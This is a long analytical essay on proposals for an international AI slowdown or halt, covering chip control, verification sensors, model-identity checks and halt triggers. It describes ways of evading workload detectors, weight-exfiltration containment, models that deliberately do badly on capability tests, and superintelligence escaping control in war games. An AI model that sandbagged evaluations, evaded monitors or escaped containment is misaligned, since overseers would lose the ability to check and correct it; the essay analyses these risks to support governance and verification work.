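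The agreement would not create a world regulator. The United States would regulate American companies and China would regulate Chinese ones, while each watched what the other allowed. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how they would get control of the chips:

1. Chip designers and factories sell new AI chips only to licensed customers.
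2. The two governments find existing chips by much the same methods as under MIRI's treaty.
3. Owners move nearly all the chips, old and new, to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. The plan calls these *whitesites*.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each side's auditors would then check that new chips go from the factories to inspected sites, and that monitoring equipment is in place at those sites and nobody has tampered with it. Alexander says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

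Kokotajlo wants research to be public partly because a company audited once a month could do as it liked between visits. If everyone can see a project all the time, outside scientists can also spot dangerous methods that an official might miss.

Smuggling could prevent this even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo imagines China admitting that it has lost track of many of its own chips, and the United States assuming that they are in a secret project. For this purpose, it is more important for Beijing to know where China's chips are than for Washington to know. He therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

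### Two ways to undo the growth in computing

A slowdown is dangerous if it ends suddenly, because countries will have kept building data centres and can then race much faster than before. Kokotajlo imagines a world one year from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, with more computing and better methods, it might be only a month away.

Kokotajlo's team proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's data centres, but only those built since the deal began. Kokotajlo expects computing to grow by a factor of ten or even a hundred while the deal holds, so destroying the new data centres would remove 90 or 99 percent of the total and return both countries roughly to where they started.

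The first method is to build a switch into the chips. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. This resembles the operating licence that Petrie designed for export controls, except that the rival issues it. Neither government would have to cross a border or fire a weapon, but both would have to trust the switches to work.

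Kokotajlo suggests a cruder method for anyone who doubts the locks. China would build its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of the United States, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, next to China. If the agreement failed, each could seize the other's sites. The staff would presumably destroy the chips first to prevent their capture, but the owner would lose the computing power either way. He recommends using both methods, though either might be enough.

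Disabling a site abroad would be less provocative than a missile strike on northern Virginia, which has many American data centres and is close to Washington. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that deliberately vulnerable sites could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's submarines and silos would survive a first strike. Data centres within a rival's reach would not, so in a false alarm each government might feel it had to act first. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could host the sites instead, and that a host might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and the right to inspect them.

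The bigger gap is that nobody can destroy what researchers have learned. By 2033 the methods would be public, and the stronger models could run on the older chips that both sides had kept. A new race would therefore start with 2033 knowledge on 2029 levels of computing. The switches would still usefully slow that race, but they would not restore the earlier situation.

### From the deal to the pause

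| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The United States can take smaller steps, such as funding verification equipment and requiring more openness from AI companies |
| 2028–2029 | An American president decides to seek a deal, and China agrees |
| About 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without the deal |
| 2031 | A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works; after a dispute, both countries ban the technique |
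| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a dividend from AI wealth, at $25,000 a year each |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause when AI matches the best human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust control of some final safeguards, such as nuclear weapons; superintelligence follows |

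Over the first year or two, other countries with AI industries or chip factories join a body the plan calls the Consortium. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. Most people would therefore experience faster change during this slowdown than ever before in their lives.

MIRI's treaty would stop frontier training at once, while Plan A would let AI improve for years and stop it at a much more dangerous level. Alexander gives several reasons for not halting immediately, including that agreements break down. The nuclear treaty New START ended in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also argues that chips and methods keep improving, so a training run that needs a giant data centre today may one day fit in a university laboratory, where inspectors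 would struggle to find it.

The plan also depends on AI to do much of the safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could learn to control superintelligence in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

Such AI might itself be dangerous, as MIRI warns, so Kokotajlo's team would at first rely on containing it. AI from other companies and countries would monitor it, and connections out of the data centre would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. A 200-gigabyte model would take 20 years to copy out at about 2,500 bits per second, but a site with millions of customers has to send out data far faster than that. Either the models would have to be much larger or something would have to check all outgoing data.

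Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted the plan. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". In replies to readers, he has said that Plan S, a much longer shutdown, is a serious proposal that might be even better.

### What could the missing chips do?

A government that signed the deal could hide some chips and keep developing AI. Kokotajlo's team considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips.

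Suppose a project like this got hold of every chip in the world that the search had missed. The monitored stock would still be larger by a factor of

98.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 66.

If the hidden 1.5 percent came to 100,000 H100s, the inspected sites would hold about 6.6 million. The hidden cluster would still be dangerous, since it could exceed MIRI's training limit a hundredfold in 12 days. But to win, its operator would have to reach superintelligence before anyone found the cluster and before the open projects got too far ahead.

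Take Kokotajlo's example of a world that is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins, and apply Tadepalli's formula for software progress. If the hidden project somehow had as much research labour as the whole industry, its lack of chips alone would cut its rate of progress to

(1 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.15,

and one year's work would take about six and a half years. If AI did all the research, its labour would shrink along with its chips, and the same work would take 66 years. Kokotajlo's team, using a more detailed model, expects a hidden project to need more than a decade, which falls between the two.

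The hidden project's share of computing would also shrink with time. If the monitored stock doubled every year, after four years it would be more than 1,000 times as large as the hidden stock. This is an advantage over a full halt, during which the hidden project might be the only one still making progress. In Plan A it would compete with open projects that kept improving until the mid-2030s. After that, the pause would give it several years to catch up.

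These calculations could change if someone discovers a far more efficient way to train AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one reader argued that researchers will probably find such a method, perhaps one that needs only modest hardware, and that Plan A would publish it to everyone. The reader would rather make it a crime to spread such knowledge. Plan A aims for most improvement to come from bigger training runs rather than new methods, and expects companies to look less hard for methods they cannot keep to themselves. The reader doubted that they would, because the transformer and most other advances came from researchers who shared their work freely. Another participant pointed out that secrecy is also risky, because if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could secretly use it.

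Kokotajlo has a more general answer to people who fear small secret projects. If 1.5 percent of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the other 98.5 percent could do it in a few months, so a world without a deal would be in even more danger. His estimate is consistent with the formula, which gives about three and a half months (24 months × 0.15). This is an argument for having some agreement, but it doesn't show that Plan A would survive if AI could advance that quickly.

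The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded. That gives China a better reason to sign than to cheat, since the deal would slow America down even if China complied, and a secret project would put that benefit at risk.

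### Could both governments want the same deal?

Friedman's main objection is political. The plan offers China access to American methods, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the terms most likely to make Congress refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as a way to hold it back. Inspections cannot solve this disagreement, because they only show whether a country is keeping to terms it has already accepted.

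Kokotajlo agrees that openness is a serious concession to China, but says the United States would give up only its lead in methods and keep its lead in computing, which the deal could lock in. His team has no strong view on the exact trade and would let negotiators adjust the terms until both sides could accept them. Friedman doubts that such terms exist, and the team's willingness to bargain doesn't show that they do.

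The case for China joining a deal depends on it falling behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique with replies from Kokotajlo, points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other areas. Its leaders may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI will ruin them. Kokotajlo conceded that such doubt would greatly weaken his argument about China, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whoever is behind gains more from one. But a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time. His best answer is that both could come to fear losing control of AI, or a war over it, regardless of which was ahead.

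Friedman also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. China is good at directing companies and building quickly, but bad at opening sensitive work to outsiders. The United States is better at independent auditing, but a president who wanted to reorganise privately owned data centres would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the states. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also demand something in return for their part in the chip supply chain.

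### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

Inspectors can count chips fairly objectively, but judging which uses are dangerous is harder, and the plan has no set procedure for settling disputes about this. In the 2031 episode, Chinese regulators consider AI that learns on the job acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a joint ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest with rules. Few governments would let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how the two would settle disputes.

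Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning signal, because radar can detect incoming missiles. For AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts, who often disagree. A government might therefore use the switch for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might even gain from destroying both countries' computing. This is the strongest objection to the switches, because a country that signed would accept a definite new danger to reduce an uncertain one.

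Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose and that he would welcome a better system. He thinks openness and mutual switches would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. He may be right about openness, but the switches are harder to defend without agreed rules for using them. The two governments could write those rules before building any switches.

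The monitoring would also give governments great power over their own citizens. According to the critique, inspectors could read nearly everything that passes through AI systems, at a time when almost all business and politics would use them. The plan would guarantee that companies kept no records of users' conversations, but only for computing equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. It would allow up to a million times as much computing, 100 billion H100-equivalents, without that guarantee. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if far more use were private and people could publish advanced models' weights. He believes surveillance would be worse under every alternative his team considered except Plan S.

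### How likely is Plan A?

The authors don't expect governments to adopt their plan. Friedman reports that they individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance when it came out. By the end of July, the range in the 80,000 Hours interview was 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it, and a later podcast from Lawfare also discusses why Kokotajlo changed his estimate. Their own analysis, as Friedman quotes it, puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Taken at face value, the later range means that the chance of governments adopting the plan and keeping it in good order for a decade is between

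0.05 × 0.52 ≈ 3 percent and 0.20 × 0.52 ≈ 10 percent.

Kokotajlo published it anyway because governments change their minds quickly in a crisis. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation before it restricted Anthropic's models in June, and the United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler's invasion. In about 100 war games his team has run, the players representing the two countries have often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had escaped human control.

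Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and limited inspections of civilian data centres. He would make concessions easy to reverse and treat Plan A as at most a distant goal. Kokotajlo has also moved towards a smaller first step. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan should perhaps have begun with the United States regulating its own companies and only then asking China to do the same. His group published its four rules for American companies eight days later.

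## Which parts exist today, and which must still be developed?

Governments could already inspect data centres, close chip factories and switch off chips. But if a rival's data centre keeps running, they cannot yet be confident that nobody is training a forbidden model there. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues listed the parts a halt might need and graded how ready the technology for each was. Researchers have since built and attacked several prototypes, so some of the grades are out of date.

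### Thirty-five measures

The list has 35 measures in six groups. A measure gets a High grade if no technological hurdles remain, a Medium if it needs significant effort before real-world use, and a Low if it has no working prototype and important aspects remain undefined.

| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking sales; inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
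| Chip manufacturing | Finding, inspecting or closing factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Use of computing | Limits on training; controls in data centres and chips | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Outside tests; auditors; whistleblowers; spies | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting spread | Security for weights; limits on open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Tracking researchers; banning some research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
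| Total | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

The grades reflect technical factors, not political ones. Shutting down a chip factory is graded High, however strongly its owner might resist, because rivals could confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use.

Three of the eight items rated Low concern features inside chips: location tracking, limits on use, and checks that new chips contain such features. The other five are software that monitors computing, controls on consumer computers, AI auditors, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

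Barnett and colleagues also judged how much five plans depend on each measure. A measure is *required* if the plan cannot work without it. It is *maybe required* if another measure might do the same job, or if it might never be needed. It is *helpful* if it is useful but not essential. Other people wrote three of the five plans, and they do not necessarily agree with the assessment. Barnett and colleagues describe the paper as a starting point.

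The table below sets each plan's main requirements, as the paper describes them, beside the grades for the matching measures.

| Plan | Main requirements | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Emergency shutdown; worldwide monitoring of computing; limits on training, research and release | High for data-centre controls and limits on release; Medium for security and research bans |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Proof that nobody is making advanced AI chips | High for spotting new factories and closing old ones; Medium for inspecting those that stay open |
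| *A Narrow Path* | Licences above a compute threshold; bans on dangerous capabilities | High for compute thresholds; Medium for capability thresholds |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Computing limits built into chips; heavier liability | Low for the chips |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Credible threats of sabotage; export controls; security for weights and methods | High for spying; Medium for security |

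All five need substantial control over computing.

### Acting late, or stopping the chips

The first two plans in the table are Barnett and colleagues' own. *Last-minute Wake-up* assumes that world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. They would first deal with the emergency, then monitor computing worldwide and strictly limit training. If inspectors could tell what the chips were doing, some could keep running. Otherwise, governments would have to switch the chips off.

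The plan would also ban research that makes AI more efficient, and might have to restrict existing models if they were dangerous. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but that would not be possible if advanced models had already leaked, or if better methods had made dangerous AI possible on very little hardware. A late start therefore makes the plan more intrusive, because it has to cover more machines.

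The *Chip Production Moratorium* would stop the world's factories from making new AI chips. It needs the least new technology because rival states could check for themselves that factories had closed, without having to learn what any data centre was doing. As a last resort, one state might impose it alone. Barnett and colleagues do not explain how, but that state would have to stop factories in other countries, presumably by sabotaging them or cutting off their supplies.

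The moratorium works best if it starts early. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, 17 months of delay would already have multiplied the stock by

10^(17 ÷ 24) ≈ 5.

They think that controls on existing chips and research would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. This looks too optimistic. If better methods kept reducing the computing needed to a third of the previous year's level, the rate MIRI assumes in its treaty, after five years the same chips could do work that would take 243 times as many today (3⁵). Progress might slow without new chips for experiments, but it would have to slow very sharply for the delay to last decades.

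### Six ways to check on a rival

Any plan that leaves large data centres running needs a way to check what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared work matches its description and follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared work, either on chips the inspectors know about or in hidden data centres. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, the paper describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

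| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in chips | Chips record what they do for confidential checks | Severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Added devices copy the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, while inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Needs new sensors and trusted computers for the analysis |
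| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages | Other countries may struggle to check the evidence |

Several imperfect layers can work well together. If three layers each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would catch it is

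1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent.

But a government that runs the secret project itself can threaten the staff and tamper with the equipment at the same time, so the failures would not be fully independent.

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, and the paper on technical requirements likewise rates whistleblowers and spying High. Baker and colleagues think a country could probably evade the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the devices had not been built or tested.

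### Can a sensor recognise training?

In training, a chip runs the model forwards, as it does in inference, but then also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this in step and pause together to exchange results, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

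Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. An operator who controls the software can fake those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. In both studies, software learned to distinguish training from other work using labelled examples.

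In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe but gave the software only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Set-up | Without disguise | Ways of hiding tested | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
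| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, up to eight at once | 98.2% classified correctly; 3.1% false alarms | 20 | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip; 17 models; 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% classified correctly | 4 | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200; one small model; 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | 5 | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected |
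| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power in five-minute samples | At least 96% detected; 1% false alarms | 8 | 27% of samples detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector had the most trouble spotting training when it involved only a small add-on to the model and took place between long stretches of ordinary inference. Their extra rule looks for the brief dip in power when the weights change. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the attackers knew how the detector worked. One attacker ran a copy of the detector and stopped training whenever the copy began to flag it. Such tricks hid up to 94 percent of the training until the detector was trained on examples of them, so inspectors should keep their detectors secret and update them often.

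Training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips, with at least 99.6 percent detected. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. It is also encouraging that Gargiulo and Kulp's methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

The strongest disguise in the simulated data centre varies the amount of work between weight updates, which blurs the regular pulse. In a small real training run, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. The 13 percent of runs that escaped detection for a day did so because they ran at particular rhythms that the detector handled badly, and watching for more days would have caught almost none of them. A state that tested the detection method in secret could choose one of those rhythms every time.

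Kimpson's approach suits a treaty better, because inspectors do not have to guess in advance how someone will cheat. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training and permitted inference took turns on the chip, usually within about three seconds. But the alarm level is set from a half-hour recording, in which the operator must run only permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to that recording, 90 seconds in total, made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

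False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a site of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, there would be

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour.

Inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The data-centre meter would produce far fewer alarms, but other workloads with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

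None of these tests measures how much extra computing someone could hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on this hidden computing from a data centre's power use. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike and that extra computing during inference can make models more capable.

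### Can inspectors confirm which model is running?

An inspector could regenerate a sample of a model's answers and compare them with the originals. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a re-run usually gives a different answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving the operator and the inspector the same random seed, the number that fixes those random choices. More than 98 percent of the tokens then match, and the rest differ only because of small rounding errors.

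Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. It detected a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. They also tried one attack, in which a dishonest operator adjusts how random the answers are until they look normal on average. This made a simpler test almost no better than guessing but did not defeat DiFR.

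The method is weaker if the inspector uses different hardware from the data centre. With the largest model, it then could not reliably detect a 10 percent increase in the randomness setting. Matching the hardware fixed this. Checking takes fairly little computing, because a chip can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. Re-checking 1 percent of a data centre's output would take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing the centre used. But the inspector needs a trusted copy of the model, which the model's owner will want to keep secret.

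Mathematical proofs could remove the need to share the model, but they take far too long to produce. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system that handles models of up to 13 billion weights and takes just under 15 minutes per proof. Karvonen and colleagues report that each proof covers only one step of the model. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation.

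Outsiders can also test a service without the company's help by comparing its answers with those of the genuine model. The survey reports that one such test typically detected altered models 77 percent of the time. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing checks either flag permitted changes as violations or miss models derived from the approved one. Missing derived models would be a serious failure during a halt, because a company could secretly improve an approved model and keep using its name. *CertClaim* proposes listing every permitted set-up in advance and testing whether any of them explains all the evidence.

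By the paper's own definitions, two of its eight Low ratings should now be Medium. Software that monitors computing has working prototypes, although its readings still need protection from tampering. Location checking also has working prototypes, which engineers have demonstrated on H100s. Limits built into chips should stay Low because flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are still at an early design stage. The High rating for monitoring data centres is fair if it means cutting the power or slowing the connections, but too generous if it means recognising disguised training.

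### Adding equipment to existing data centres

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, argues that knowing the share of computing used for training is not enough. A country might run an approved model for a forbidden purpose, so inspectors need a record of every piece of work. Cankaya would collect it with equipment added to existing data centres:

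1. Network taps copy the data going to and from the AI servers.
2. The taps send the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, while the owner keeps the record itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose records at random. The owner must load them into computers with no outside connection, and the fingerprints show whether anyone has changed them.
4. Those computers re-run the work and disclose only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on the approved list.

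Because a country that wants to cheat secretly must escape detection every time, even sparse checks can deter it. If inspectors checked one record in 1,000 and a secret project produced 5,000 forbidden ones, they would have a

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

chance of picking at least one. This works only if the taps record the forbidden work. The design therefore also needs guards, inspections of the wiring, and ways to account for the chips' spare capacity and wipe their memory.

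A mismatch could result from cheating, a faulty chip or a software error. Cankaya wants both countries to agree in advance how they would investigate, with the owner disclosing more at each stage until they know the cause. Without such a procedure, a country that cheated could blame a malfunction, or the treaty could collapse because a real malfunction was mistaken for cheating.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At about $30,000 per H100, those limits would be $3 billion and $300 million per million chips. He also wants installation to take weeks or months. These are design targets, not estimates based on a finished system.

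### Using inspectors now

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could begin a slowdown without any of this equipment. Each could send inspectors into the other's AI companies, allowed to read internal messages, code and records of every job run on the chips. Most companies already keep such records, and many track what employees type. Inspectors could also question staff, look at the hardware, and use AI to search the records for violations.

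This would work for research as well as training. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and find out whether those jobs improve capabilities, which they could not learn from a power meter. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision.

Each country's inspectors would learn how the other's best models work. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal most of those secrets. That may be true of the companies' methods today, but governments are trying to improve security, and few would let in a rival's inspectors just because their current defences are poor.

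The argument is also weaker against a government that helps a company cheat, because the government could give inspectors false records and move the real project elsewhere. The AI Frontiers proposal would use much the same methods as MIRI's treaty to find hidden sites, so smuggled chips would be a problem here too.

### How long would the rest take?

The estimates differ mainly because they are about different things.

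| Approach | What is missing | Time needed | Works on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Permission, access and staff | Could start once governments agree | Yes |
| Equipment in data centres | Tested taps, sensors and secure computers | One to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A* | Yes |
| Secure features in new chips | Better designs, then years of replacing old chips | 18 months to four years for the design, according to CNAS; roughly four more to spread | Mostly no |

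Plan A is more optimistic than MIRI in large part because it relies on auditors who visit known data centres and check equipment there. Three of MIRI's eight Low ratings matter only if the chips themselves must report or restrict their use. Barnett and colleagues also give inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres a High rating, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Cankaya's later design also avoids new chips, so MIRI's own work has moved in the same direction.

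*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports a position between the two. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would require major investment to develop and install equipment.

Even monitoring equipment outside the chip has to survive attack by a government that can study copies of it in secret. *Introducing Plan A* describes the monitoring as "very-near-future technology", and its author has recommended grants to groups developing it. A first version is plausible within one to two years, but the evidence does not yet show that it would stop a determined state.

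Governments would not have to wait for verification equipment if they were willing to switch off every chip they could not check. The equipment would mainly let them keep more AI services running and protect more secrets.

Engineers have begun to combine the parts. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack, and that team will publish both failures and successes. IFP's proposed verification consortium would fund more work of this kind.

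The pilots are still tiny. The largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight chips, while a frontier data centre can have more than 100,000. Amodo also hosted the H200 hardware for both probe experiments, so nobody yet knows how well those results carry over to other chips and sites. More money would not solve this immediately, because few people have the right skills. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya urgently appeals for people with experience in networking, hardware and security to help build the taps.

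## What would turn readiness into a halt, and who would decide?

A government with inspectors, legal powers and lockable chips also needs to know when to use them. A *trigger* is the event, measurement or decision that moves a plan from preparation to restriction. The plans use five kinds of trigger: a failed capability test, a training run above a size limit, an incident, an estimated risk above a ceiling, and a political decision with no fixed criterion.

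### How each trigger can go wrong

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Coordinated pausing depends on such tests. They can fire too early, because a high score does not prove danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite Luca Righetti's point that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. Adding tests catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. If a model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

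1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

The trigger fires too late if a developer uses a model internally for months and tests it only before release. It never fires if no test covers the dangerous ability, or if the model deliberately does badly on the tests.

A regulator can check a training-size limit before training starts, because it requires only a count of operations, but the number is hard to choose. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored would reach 10²¹ in about 17 hours, so a limit that low would cover many harmless projects.

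Any compute limit also goes out of date as methods improve. If they improved at the rate MIRI assumes and officials reviewed the limit once a year, as one proposal suggests, then by each review a training run at the limit could achieve what took three times as much compute when the limit was set. Reviews every two months, which other researchers prefer, would reduce that increase to about 20 percent (3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2). A limit that counts only the main training run might never trigger a halt, because a company could get the same ability from post-training or from extra compute during inference. Researchers disagree about whether to count these.

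An incident trigger requires investigators to establish what happened and that an AI system caused it. The AI Kill Switch Act uses this kind of trigger. It can fire too early, over a trivial malfunction, or too late, because something has to go wrong first. It may not fire at all if officials cannot agree on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable one. The advantage of an incident is that it brings political support. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to concrete harm, and therefore want companies to report incidents now.

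A risk ceiling requires a forecast. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging several assessors' estimates, but an average can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent a month and three equally weighted assessors say 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5 percent. The average is 0.9 percent, so the company carries on, perhaps mistakenly, even though one assessor thinks the risk is two and a half times the ceiling. If that assessor had said 3 percent, the company would have had to change course because of one person's opinion, which could also be a mistake.

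Assessors also need to agree on what they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project finds it hard to say when an AI takeover becomes irreversible. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but might be hard for assessors to agree on.

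Political leaders can decide on a halt without any measurement, but they have to be persuaded. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both begin with such a decision. Leaders could act too early in a panic, for example with the ban on new data centres that IFP fears. They could also act too late, as players often did in the AI Futures Project's war games, or never. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* calls it a fragile assumption that the world still has the political capacity to stop. Fixed triggers do not remove this problem, because governments still have to sign any treaty that contains them.

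### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues try to make signing easier by asking governments to agree now and stop only if an audit goes badly. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. One of them, Otto Barten, published a first version in TIME in November 2024. Under that version, countries including the United States and China would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point.

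The 2025 version works in four steps:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve. They may add other measures.
2. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold undergoes audits of the model, of its information security and of how it manages risk.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
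4. If it does, the countries in the treaty make sure that its development pauses.

The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. It would ideally cover civilian and military models from both companies and governments. Several earlier proposals would let a joint international laboratory build larger models than anyone else may, but Scholefield and colleagues allow no such exception.

The model audit consists of capability tests and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. It takes place during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so a developer could not postpone it until release. Some testers must be public officials with partial or full access to the model's inner workings. The security audit checks how well the developer protects its weights, code and data from theft. The governance audit covers emergency plans and *safety culture*, meaning whether staff put safety first in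 practice. Nuclear inspectors already assess safety culture by reading a plant's documents and interviewing its employees. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits.

The institutes could also demand a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level. In 2024 Barten suggested a level of about 0.002 percent a year for loss of control, which he described as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1 percent a month would allow each company a yearly risk of

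1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4 percent,

or about 5,700 times as much. Since nobody can yet measure such small risks, regulators who applied Barten's figure strictly would have to refuse almost any new frontier model, and the conditional treaty would become a halt in all but name. The 2025 version leaves the acceptable level to the institutes.

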